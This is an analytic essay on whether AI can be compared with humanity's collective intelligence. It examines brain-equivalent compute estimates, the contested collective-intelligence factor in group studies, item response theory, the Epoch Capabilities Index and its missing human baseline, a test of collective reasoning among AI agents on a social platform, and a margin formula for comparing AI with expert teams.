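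Even if everyone agreed that 10^15 FLOP/s is equivalent to one brain, we would learn little about intelligence by comparing the total computing power of AI and humanity, because the number of operations a computer can perform doesn't determine what it can do. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That made it equivalent to 400 brains by this estimate, but nobody had a program that would make it do the work of even one person. Carlsmith stresses that the right software may be very hard to create, and that creating it with machine learning also takes hardware. One image classifier used about 10^10 operations to label a picture, but its training had taken about 10^19, a billion times as many.

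Better software also lets the same chip do more. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over the past decade. If that continued for 4.9 years, each chip would do about 200 times as much as now, a bigger gain than the 91-fold increase in hardware needed for AI's total to match humanity's. AI could therefore outperform humanity well before the hardware totals matched.

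Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Musk said in 2024 that AI computers were multiplying at the same rate. Growth in effective compute cannot be combined with Carlsmith's estimate, because it compares today's programs with older programs, and nobody has measured how efficient any of them are compared with the brain's "program". Ignoring this problem and applying the tenfold rate would close the 91-fold gap by mid-2028.

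Operations per second are an incomplete measure even of what hardware can do. A chip running a large AI model may spend much of its time waiting for data, so its memory and its links to other chips also matter. When Li accounted for these, the world's capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit operations.

Carlsmith's figure for the human brain covers everything a brain does, and most of that isn't solving problems. Roughly four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement, and people spend a third of their lives asleep. Another option is to count only the brains of researchers. The six million researchers assumed earlier would have a total of 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and the AI chips of July 2026 already have about 15 times that. Counting only researchers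 therefore moves the date when AI's computing power overtakes humanity's from the next decade to the past.

Epoch AI adds a chip to its total once it is delivered and ready for installation, even if it then sits idle for months until a data centre opens. It rates the chips in use at their peak speed, whatever they are doing, including those that generate videos.

### Compute as a bound and as an input

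A defender of the measure could say that it was meant only to show whether AI is still held back by a lack of hardware, not whether it is smarter than humanity. This is a sensible use of Carlsmith's numbers. If the stock of computing power reached 8 × 10^24 operations per second, it would probably be enough to run a human-level mind for every person alive. If AI still fell short of humanity, the likelier explanations would be software, training data or memory. Allowing 10^21 FLOP/s per brain would make one over 90% confident that there was enough computing power, but at current growth the stock would not reach that level until 2046.

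If AI's total is lower than humanity's, humanity is not necessarily ahead, because Carlsmith estimated how much computing power is enough to match a brain, not how much is necessary. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov at chess with about 10^10 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the lowest figure in the table.

Compute may be more useful for forecasting ability. Genewein and colleagues note that it has grown steadily for a decade or more, which makes it easier to extrapolate than the abilities it will produce. They also cite scaling laws, formulas fitted to past AI systems, which have predicted quite well how performance improves with more compute, at least over a limited range. This gives some support to Musk's view that intelligence comes down to chips and electricity. But Genewein and colleagues leave open how ability will grow as compute increases. It might grow in proportion to effective compute,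 or each tenfold increase might add only one step of the same size. In the second case, a machine with the computing power of eight billion brains would be about ten steps above a machine with the computing power of one brain, and adding up operations would greatly exaggerate the difference.

Another approach is to estimate how many copies of an existing AI model the chips could run, without comparing chips to brains. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of the fast memory that AI chips need to estimate how many chips manufacturers could build. It finds that the chips produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. Together, these agents could easily work more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States.

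This conversion is better than Carlsmith's here because engineers can measure how much hardware an existing model uses. But it still gives an amount of work, which varies at least tenfold depending on the model chosen. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred million of them may amount to far fewer independent attempts.

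## Intelligence tests for groups of people

Musk's Davos forecast was about what people can achieve together, and computing power is only an input to that. Since 2010 psychologists have tried to measure this ability by giving small groups something like an IQ test. If a group's score meant as much as a person's, it might provide the scale the forecast lacks, with two strangers near the bottom, a good research institute much higher up and humanity at the top.

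### From individuals to groups

Group tests use statistical methods from tests of individuals. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who are good at one kind of mental task are usually good at other kinds too. This wasn't inevitable, since practising one skill takes time away from another. Psychologists call the statistical summary of this tendency the general factor, or g, and IQ tests mainly measure it. A test takes an hour or less, and the result helps to predict school grades, success in many jobs and life expectancy.

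g comes from differences between people. If everyone had identical scores, nobody could calculate it, however clever or stupid they all were.

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) examines whether groups differ from one another in the same way. It defines a group's collective intelligence, or c, as its general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks. In the first study, 40 randomly assembled groups of three each spent up to five hours brainstorming, solving visual puzzles, making moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing a text together. The researchers chose these tasks to cover four kinds of group work: generating ideas, choosing answers, negotiating and carrying out a plan.

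The collective intelligence factor comes out of the scores in four steps.

1. Put the tasks on a common scale. For each task, subtract the average score of all the groups and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The average typing score was 596 and the standard deviation 264, so a group that scored 860 gets +1.
2. Correlate every pair of tasks across the groups. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two tasks rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Five tasks make ten pairs, and their correlations ran from 0.12 (brainstorming and moral reasoning) to 0.50 (puzzles and typing), with an average of 0.28.
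3. Find the weighted combination of the five scores that best captures the differences between groups. This is the first component. Tasks that correlate strongly with the others get larger weights.
4. Apply the weights to each group's scores to get its c score.

The percentage that researchers usually report is the first component's share of the total variance, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. If k tasks all correlate with one another at r, the share is

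(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

If five tasks all correlate at 0.3, the first component explains (1 + 4 × 0.3) ÷ 5 = 44% of the variance. At the average correlation of 0.28, it would explain 42%. Woolley and colleagues found slightly more, 43%, because the real correlations were uneven and the component could give more weight to the tasks that correlated more strongly. The next component explained only 18%.

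A share of 43% is less impressive than it sounds, because the first component would explain 20% even if the five tasks were completely unrelated. It would explain a little more in a real sample, where some tasks correlate by chance, and the researchers put the threshold for a factor at about 28%. The 43% also includes variation specific to single tasks. When the researchers counted only the variation that the tasks shared, the figure fell to 31%.

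The original paper notes that the first factor in tests of individuals generally explains 30% to 50% of the variance, and later researchers have used this range as a benchmark for groups. But the share depends on the number of tasks. If all the correlations between tasks are 0.3, the first factor explains 37% of the variance with ten tasks and 53% with three. Even with three unrelated tasks, it explains 33%, which is within the range. The benchmark can therefore be misleading, as it is for a study of 86 online groups by Barlow and Dennis. According to the figures in *g versus c*, a review by Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), all three correlations between the study's tasks were negative, so groups that did well on one task tended to do slightly worse on the others. The first component still explained 42% of the variance. Barlow and Dennis sensibly concluded that they had not found a general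 factor.

### Predicting the next task

A factor is more useful if it predicts performance on tasks that weren't in the test. At the end of the first study, each group played checkers against a computer. The groups' c scores correlated with their results at 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variance in those results (0.52 squared). The correlation was only 0.18 for the members' average IQ and 0.13 for the highest IQ in the group.

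Woolley and colleagues then tested another 152 groups of two to five people, for a total of 192 groups and 699 people. The first component explained 44% of the variance this time. The new task was to design a building under strict rules, and c predicted the results less well, with a correlation of 0.28. The researchers also had 63 people do the design task alone. Their IQs correlated with their results at 0.33, but for groups, the correlation between the members' average IQ and the group's result was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

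How a group's members work together might explain more of c than their IQs do. Across the two studies, c had a correlation of only 0.15 with the members' average IQ and 0.26 with their skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. It was also lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking. Much of the paper's appeal was that these results suggested a group of ordinary people could outperform a group of brilliant ones by cooperating better, and that a short test could identify such groups.

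### Weak links and lazy groups

*The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Crede and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed six published samples and found that the general factor, c, explained little of the variance on many of the tasks, which suggests that it is not very general. According to Rowe, Hattie and Hester's review, c accounted for about half of the differences between groups in solving puzzles and in typing in the original study, a third in planning the shopping trip, 13% in moral reasoning and 10% in brainstorming. In the second study, it accounted for about 1% of the differences in moral reasoning.

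In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Marcus Credé says he thinks group dynamics are too complex for one factor to predict a team's effectiveness, which depends on leadership, communication and decision-making skills, among other things. He was not surprised that the original paper had been popular in business, where managers are always looking for a "silver bullet".

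The reanalysis also suggested that the correlations might come partly from groups that weren't trying. If five tasks are otherwise unrelated, but one group in ten is bored and scores two standard deviations lower on all of them, any two tasks correlate at 0.26 and the first component explains 41% of the variance. These figures are almost the same as the original study's, but in this example boredom alone produces the correlations. The members' abilities could have a similar effect, because a group with three able people will probably do well at most tasks.

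Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data support neither explanation. They agreed that the tests needed improvement but disputed the critics' interpretation of the weak links between c and some of the tasks. Rowe and his colleagues, who are sceptical of c themselves, give a better reason not to dismiss it because of weak links. When 85 people took an ordinary four-part IQ test, the general factor, g, accounted for an average of 30% of the variance in each part, about the same as c does for groups. Rejecting c because its average link to the tasks is weak would therefore mean rejecting g in that test too.

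Whether lack of effort is a flaw in the data depends on what the score is for. A manager choosing between teams may not care why one of them does badly at everything. But Genewein and colleagues use a definition of superintelligence that compares AI with the best a well-coordinated group could achieve, and a bored group's laboratory results are a poor guide to that.

### The members' own intelligence

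The psychologists Bates and Gupta reached the opposite conclusion about IQ in 2017. They tested 106 groups in Britain and India and found that the members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. In the original studies, average IQ had a correlation of 0.15 with c, which means it accounted for 2% of the differences.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of this gap. Bates and Gupta gave groups tasks that resemble parts of an IQ test, such as filling in missing letters. Typing a text together or agreeing on a shopping trip depends more on coordination. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) deliberately used problems with a single correct answer in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*. They gave 105 pairs of Australian students visual puzzles, trick questions in arithmetic and a test of applying rules to a choice between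 products. Individual intelligence correlated with the pairs' collective intelligence at 0.65, which accounts for 42% of the variance. They also found some role for reading emotions, but none for taking equal turns to speak.

Some of that correlation came from the study's design, because the individuals and the pairs answered different halves of the same puzzle test. Blanchard and colleagues note that pairs may also depend more on raw ability than larger groups do, since two people have little to coordinate. They see their approach as a complement to the original one.

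In the OECD chapter *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, Woolley responds that studies which find a larger role for individual ability tend to use too many tasks that depend on individual skill. This is a fair description of the critics' tests, but it is also a problem for c. If the importance of IQ can range from 2% to 80% depending on the tasks, the choice of tasks largely determines whether the test measures the members' individual ability or their teamwork.

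### Who finds the factor

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which Woolley co-wrote, contains the largest collection of evidence for a single factor. It combines 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, and c explained 44% of the variance, both almost identical to the original figures. The best predictor of c was how the members worked together, followed by their individual skill and then the make-up of the group. Woolley says the group's process is more than twice as important as individual skill.

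That comparison needs some caution, because the researchers measure effort and coordination from the online test system's records of what each member does during the test. Measures of how well people worked during a test have an advantage in predicting their scores on it.

A more serious objection, raised by Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) in *High-performing teams*, is that all 22 studies came from the original researchers and their collaborators, who had published only about half of them. The combined analysis also left out other published studies, most of which conflict with its conclusions.

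Rowe and his co-authors had included those other studies in their 2021 review, which covers 19 samples and 1,359 groups. (The nearly identical total is a coincidence.) Woolley and people affiliated with her reproduced the factor in all 12 of their samples, but independent researchers failed partly or completely to reproduce it in each of the other seven.

This pattern is worrying, but it doesn't show that c doesn't exist. The independent samples were small (26 to 86 groups each) and used different tasks. The results described as failures also varied widely. Bates and Gupta did find a first factor that explained 40% to 50% of the variance, but they attributed it to the members' IQ. Still, a careful forecaster would not rely on a measurement that works reliably only for its inventors. An experiment designed jointly by both camps, with tasks agreed in advance and several hundred groups, would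 be more informative than another combined analysis of the existing data.

Rowe and his co-authors also collected the evidence on how well c predicts a group's performance on later tasks. In eight samples with 857 groups, the correlation was 0.26 (plausible range 0.10 to 0.40), half the figure for the checkers game. All but one of these samples came from Woolley and her colleagues. Members' average IQ had a correlation of only 0.06 with performance in five samples, but three earlier analyses of research on teams that did not involve c had put that correlation at 0.28. A conventional IQ test may therefore predict a group's performance about as well as the group test does.

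### One factor or several

The average correlation between tasks also can't show whether groups have one general ability or several separate ones. Suppose a test has four tasks that all correlate at 0.3. The first component explains 47.5% of the variance, and each of the others explains 17.5%. Now suppose the tasks form two pairs, with correlations of 0.7 within each pair and 0.1 between them. The average correlation is still 0.3 and the first component still explains 47.5%, but the second now explains 37.5%. In this second case, a group's performance on one pair of tasks barely predicts its performance on the other.

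Something similar happened in a 2024 study by Rowe and colleagues, in which 29 groups of Australian students completed two vocabulary tests, visual puzzles, a brainstorming task and a memory test about a short film. The average correlation between the tasks was 0.26, close to the original 0.28. But a two-factor model fitted the results better than a one-factor model. One factor covered the vocabulary tests, which depend on acquired knowledge, and the other covered the remaining tasks. The correlation between the two factors was only 0.25.

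A sample of 29 groups is too small to settle the question. Neither model fitted well by the usual standards, but the researchers could not rule either out. The evidence that group scores predict performance on other tasks was also mixed. The groups' total scores had almost no relationship with their performance in an exercise about surviving on the moon (a correlation of 0.11). Among the 30 students who shared their marks for group assignments, however, the group score correlated with those marks at 0.47, slightly higher than the 0.40 for individual IQ.

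In November 2025 Kommol and colleagues proposed a compromise in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, a hierarchical model with three factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning. They report that it explains the data better than the plausible alternatives, especially for established groups that have had time to develop ways of thinking together. Tests of individuals have a similar structure, with abilities such as memory and reasoning below g, so three factors don't rule out a general one.

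But the new model does little to resolve doubts about replication, because it appears to be a new analysis of the data used by Riedl and colleagues. Both papers report the same totals of 22 studies, 5,279 people and 1,356 groups. Graf, Gimpel and Barlow also divided group ability differently in *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams*, finding three factors for idea generation, conflict resolution and task execution.

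Another possibility is that a single factor exists only for some kinds of work. Blanchard and colleagues describe a comparison of past experiments in which c appeared for well-structured tasks, which have a clear route to one correct answer, but not for open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable solutions. If this is right, c applies least to the problems people most need large organisations to solve, such as running an economy or ending a war.

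### Why humanity has no c score

Even if critics and defenders of c settled their disagreements, they would have no way to use it to judge the Davos forecast. The most basic obstacle is that a c score, like an IQ score, only shows how a group compares with others. Zero means average ability rather than no ability, and a group that scores 2 is not twice as capable as one that scores 1. If every group in a sample doubled its result on every task, all the c scores would stay the same.

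These tests also can't score humanity as a whole, because there is only one humanity. The calculation starts with how many standard deviations each group is from the average of all the groups. With a single group, both the distance and the standard deviation are zero, so the result is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Correlations between tasks can't be calculated from a single group either. A researcher could test countries or companies instead, but that would only rank them against each other.

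Another way around this would be to let all of humanity take the test as one team and measure how far it scored above the existing small groups, but many of the tasks leave little room for improvement. The groups in this research have had between two and six members, and the test usually lasts an hour or two. Eight billion people can't plan a much better shopping trip than one careful family, and a puzzle test has a maximum score. Rowe and his co-authors describe an experiment in which researchers combined people's answers to a set of visual puzzles by taking the most common answer to each. The average individual had an IQ of 122, and groups of 12 did as well as someone with an IQ of 145. With a few more people, a group might get every puzzle right, and adding members after that couldn't raise its score.

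Humanity's advantage over a small group comes mostly from the division of labour and knowledge built up over generations. Neither has much effect on what a group does in two hours. *Collective intelligence in teams*, a review of research on c, treats c as a property of teams and leaves out the wisdom of crowds because that belongs to a higher level of analysis.

A forecaster could still write a clear question about groups of the right size: "Will a team of AI agents score higher than 99% of 1,000 human groups of four on the Test of Collective Intelligence by the end of 2031?" The test exists, and groups take it online. The question would leave little ambiguity if it also specified the version of the test and the AI system. But a yes would only mean that AI had outperformed groups of four, and it might not mean that AI was more intelligent than they were.

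The typing task shows why. In the first study by Woolley and colleagues, the best of the 40 groups had a c score of 1.56. A simple program that copied text instantly might score 10,000 for typing, about 36 standard deviations above the average. Even if it did as badly as the worst group on each of the other four tasks, its c score would be about 10 with the weights from that study. The program would appear far more collectively intelligent than any of the groups, although it did well only at copying.

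The question's author could drop typing or limit the points for it, but other tasks have similar problems. In one game on the current test, each member privately picks a number. Everyone gains the most if all pick the highest number, but anyone who picks high loses points if someone else picks low. According to Woolley, the game tests how a group resolves conflicting motives, and people need some trust to do well at it. Copies of one AI model could do well just by thinking alike. A task that measures cooperation in people may therefore measure something else in machines, which would be a failure of construct validity. Extracting a general factor from the scores of AI models alone avoids this problem but doesn't put the models on the same scale as human groups.

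### If the factor were confirmed

If independent laboratories tested thousands of groups, all found the same factor, and showed that members' IQs could not explain it, this would be strong evidence that organisation contributes to a group's ability. Musk's "sum of human intelligence" leaves out that contribution.

The test could also help to choose the human side of a contest. In the imaginary engineering contest, a sceptic could object that the AI had beaten a team that worked together badly. To address this, the foundation could test many small teams beforehand and recruit the best. The benefit would be modest unless c predicted performance better than it has so far. With a correlation of 0.26, the top tenth of teams on the test would, on average, do better on a new task than about two-thirds of all teams. The foundation would still have to organise the selected teams into a workforce of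 1,000, which the test does not cover.

To learn about larger groups, researchers could give the same difficult problems to groups of 5, 50 and 500 people, with weeks to work on them, and measure how much performance improves with size. The results would be more relevant to the Davos forecast than c, because extrapolating from small groups to humanity requires knowing what the extra people add. Studies of c were designed to find out why some groups do better than others, not how performance changes as a group grows, so they compare groups of about the same size or adjust for size when they differ.

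## Placing AI systems and human groups on one scale

Group tests rank human groups and leaderboards rank AI models, so comparing the two requires a single scale for people, teams and AI systems. The Legg-Hutter score would provide one, but nobody can calculate it. Examiners use a more practical method to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI has adapted this method to AI models, but adding people to the same scale is harder.

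### One curve for ability and difficulty

Item response theory, which underlies many standardised exams, gives each test-taker an ability and each question, or item, a difficulty in the same units. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If a = 1, the chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

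Two students can share this scale even if they answered none of the same questions, as long as other students' answers link their tests. But each question's difficulty must stay fixed. If a question leaks into an AI model's training data, it becomes easier for that model, which then appears more able than it is. The order of the questions from easiest to hardest must also be the same for everyone on the scale.

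People and machines often break this last condition. Suppose the average person gets 95% of common-sense questions and 30% of chemistry questions right, while an AI model gets 60% and 90%. On a test with 80 common-sense questions and 20 chemistry questions, the person scores 82 and the AI 66. If the proportions are reversed, the AI scores 84 and the person 43, so the winner depends on the mix of questions. Examiners usually drop questions whose relative difficulty differs between groups of students, but doing so here would remove much of what distinguishes people from machines.

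### Why a perfect score has no position

Suppose a test has ten items, all with a = 1 and b = 0. The best estimate of a test-taker's ability is the θ at which the formula predicts their actual share of correct answers. Five correct answers give an estimate of 0, and nine give an estimate of 2.2. Ten correct answers give no finite estimate, because the formula predicts less than 100% at every finite θ. An ability of 5 makes a perfect score 93.5% likely, an ability of 10 makes it 99.95% likely, and higher abilities always fit slightly better.

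A perfect score still sets a lower limit on ability, since anyone below about 1.05 would have less than a 5% chance of getting everything right, but it can't set an upper limit. A score of zero can't set a lower limit. For example, OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better.

Saturation is therefore a measurement problem, and it is worst for humanity as a whole because people generally write exam questions that somebody can already answer. If humanity gets credit whenever anyone alive can answer, it scores close to 100% on almost every exam, and the score doesn't show how far its ability exceeds what the exam tests. An AI system could at best tie with humanity on such a test. To place humanity on the scale, a test needs problems that nobody has solved, or a time limit short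 enough that even a large, organised group fails to solve some problems.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the same curve for whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A model's predicted score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. They fitted all three sets of numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three or fewer.

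The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose all the slopes are 1. Model A scores 50% on an old benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the same benchmark, so its capability is two units higher than A's. B scores only 27% on a new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above B's capability. Model C scores 73% on the new benchmark, so its capability is one unit above that benchmark's difficulty and four units above A's capability.

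Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reading test. For the published index, which now combines 41 benchmarks and has no maximum score, Epoch AI gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

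Both anchors are AI models. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* acknowledges that the index has no human baseline and no score that corresponds to AGI. Its closest equivalent to a human anchor is a link to the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Capability scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85), and the fitted formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. Ho and colleagues call this interpretation of the scores fairly speculative. It also ties the index to the hours of individual workers and does not account for what a group could do in the same time.

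The index would be easy to use in a forecasting question because anyone could check the record score. If the trend continues, the record will be about 245 at the end of 2031. But nobody knows whether humanity would score 180, 245 or 1,000 on the same scale.

Even an AI system's score can change slightly without a new test, because Epoch AI refits the whole model when new results arrive. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported a score of 161 for Claude Fable 5, and a later Epoch AI table lists 162.48. The difference is more than a month of progress at the current rate. Manifold, a prediction-market site, has a question on the highest score of 2026. If the meaning of the scores changes, the person resolving the question can adjust them or declare the result ambiguous.

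Saturation causes larger shifts. On a logistic curve, the step from 99% to 99.9% is as large as the step from 50% to 91%. A benchmark with a few wrong answers in its key can't measure such a step, and a score of exactly 100% has no finite position. One remedy is to clip perfect scores to a number slightly below 100%. On WinoGrande, with its slope of 1, clipping at 99.9% instead of 99% would by itself raise a model's implied capability by 2.3 units, more than twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The model's other results would reduce this shift but might not eliminate it. Epoch AI changed its statistical method to get better estimates of uncertainty, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Tim H (2026) then objected, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, that the results depend on the clipping value.

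*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the more basic objection that modelling assumptions determine the size of the index's intervals, as they do for IQ. Epoch AI intends a rise from 140 to 150 to be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. This equivalence follows from the choice of a logistic curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The order of the models would change much less, so the index is more reliable for ranking two systems than for measuring the gap between them.

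### Adding people to the index

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to supply the missing human baseline by treating groups of people as if they were AI models. It collected human scores from published studies and placed them on the scale used by Ho and colleagues. Average people scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, experts in a field 2.54, committees of experts 2.97 and top performers 4.53. GPT-5, then the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81. The lab forecast that AI would reach the top performers' level by October 2027.

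This is close to what a forecaster would want, since it puts a human collective and an AI system on one axis, but the data behind it are thin. The committee's position rests on two results. The first is a 35% score from a FrontierMath contest in which teams totaling about 40 strong students and specialists had four and a half hours. That score counts every problem that any team solved. The second is a figure of 79.6% on a finance benchmark, but it measures how often experts agreed with one another, not how well they performed, and no committee worked on those tasks together.

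The "top performer" is at least two people: a mathematician who got 90% on a set of competition problems and the best player on a geography benchmark. The top performer's score is 1.56 units above the committee's, but they took different tests, so the gap doesn't show that one brilliant person outperforms 40 specialists.

When the lab first included all 38 benchmarks, average people ranked above experts. Researchers had mostly given ordinary people common-sense tests, on which AI models used to do poorly, and had given experts difficult science exams. The index counted the common-sense tests as hard because the models had failed them, so people who passed them received high scores. The lab restored the expected order by removing eight benchmarks that differed in difficulty for people and AI. Its forecast therefore covers only technical and scientific questions and leaves out the area where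 people had the biggest advantage.

### A general factor across AI models

A single scale is easier to defend if AI models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. That implies a typical correlation between benchmarks of about 0.75, compared with 0.28 between the tasks in the original study of human groups. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) says that a single factor usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance among individual people, and cites an earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac that found 66% across 591 models.

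Part of this factor comes from progress over time. If researchers tested children aged five to fifteen on arithmetic, spelling and the long jump, the three scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at all three. AI models similarly improve with each generation. Krakauer controlled for this by subtracting the score expected from each model's release date. For 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so progress over time explains some of the factor but not most of it.

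Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as models have become more specialised. With four benchmarks, its share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next six months and 64% after that. The last figure comes from only four models. In a sample that small, four unrelated benchmarks would produce a first component of roughly 60% by chance, so the figure can't show whether the factor has weakened. Krakauer calls the results provisional.

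After removing the general factor, he finds that the remaining correlations among five benchmarks are mostly negative, averaging −0.24, and he takes this as a further sign of specialisation. But all five contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. The remainders must then sum to about zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The positive correlations that remain, between hard mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

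There is other evidence that one number hides real differences. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's model scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower overall score, 164, but a higher one for software, 167. A high index score also doesn't guarantee competence at a job, since the two models at the top of the index both fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee when Hong (2026) tested them in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

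### Why it need not be the human factor

A general factor summarises how the members of a population differ, so its meaning depends on the population. People differ in their genes, health and schooling. AI models differ in size, training methods and release date, but their training data overlap heavily, and developers try to do well on the main benchmarks. Any of these could produce a strong factor, so finding one in both people and AI models doesn't show that the same ability lies behind both.

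One approach is to test whether people and models find the same things hard. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten AI models and eleven people two kinds of task. In one, they searched for tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes they had already ruled out. In the other, they sorted cards by a rule that changed without warning. Both tasks had easier and harder versions, with text or pictures.

People largely found the same versions hard, with a median correlation of 0.79 between one person's results and another's. Among the models, only GPT-5 (0.72) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.79) had results that correlated similarly with people's. The correlations for the other eight were near zero or negative, so some did relatively well on versions that people found hard. In the box task, people mainly struggled to remember which boxes they had opened. The models were given the full history, but several still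 failed to use it when the boxes appeared as pictures.

Eleven people is a small sample, and AI developers have since replaced most of these models. The two that resembled people were also among the strongest, so the mismatch may shrink as models improve. But any joint scale relies on the assumption that an item has one difficulty for everyone, and for now the mismatch undermines that assumption.

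### A society of AI agents

If people and AI don't share a scale, one can still ask whether a group of AI systems gains anything from being a group. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, put this question to MoltBook, a social media platform with over two million AI agents. They define collective intelligence as a group result that is better than the best result any member could achieve alone:

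g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ

The fᵢ are the members' individual results, g is the group's result, and I is the way the members interact. This is a stricter standard than c, which compares groups with other groups.

The researchers planted agents that looked like ordinary users and posted tasks at three levels. The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. The middle level used school arithmetic problems, with the necessary facts scattered across several agents' comments. At the lowest level, agents only had to add the next number to a count in a thread.

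The society did badly at all three tasks, mainly because most posts got no reply. On the exam, 98.4% of the posts received no comments. At least one comment contained the right answer for 0.19% of the questions, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone, answered 7.0% and 15.7% correctly. Of 103 arithmetic posts, 93 got no reply, although 11 of the 12 attempts at a solution were correct. Of 50 counting posts, 35 got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 comments on the rest continued the count correctly.

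The huge gap on the exam is therefore weak evidence of how well the agents reason together. Of the 35 questions that did attract comments, four received a correct answer from at least one agent, and the discussion as a whole reached the correct answer on three. Working alone, GPT-5.2 solved five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved seven. These numbers are too small to rank the society against the single models, let alone to show that discussion made the answers worse.

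Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that a large number of agents doesn't by itself produce collective intelligence. But nobody had asked these agents to work together, and people on a social network would probably leave most exam questions unanswered too. A company that gave the same agents roles, deadlines and a shared goal might get very different results.

No human group took the test, and a human result would not have settled which side was more capable, because the inequality measures what a group adds to its own members. Weak members make it easier to satisfy. A group of agents that scores 30% when its best member scores 25% meets the definition, while a team of scientists that scores 60% when its best member scores 65% does not.

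### A margin over teams of experts

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, compares AI with human teams directly. The name refers to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. Chojecki's version runs from fixed automation (AAI-0) to full AGI (AAI-4), with superintelligence (AAI-5) beyond that. To reach AAI-5, an AI system must outperform ensembles of human experts in every family of tasks, where a family is a set of at least five related tasks. Each task gets a score from 0 to 1, and the margin for a family is

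m = (average AI score − average expert score) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

where n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two sides' scores. The suggested threshold is m ≥ 2. Here is a family of five tasks with invented scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Experts | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
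| Difference | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.071. Dividing by √5 gives 0.032, and 0.05 ÷ 0.032 gives a margin of 1.6, so the AI falls short.

The AI can pass without getting any better if it is tested on more tasks. If its average lead and the spread stay the same, using 20 tasks doubles the margin to 3.2. With 20,000 tasks, an average lead of 0.001 would be enough to pass. The formula measures how sure one can be that the AI is ahead on tasks of this kind, and one can be very sure of even a tiny lead.

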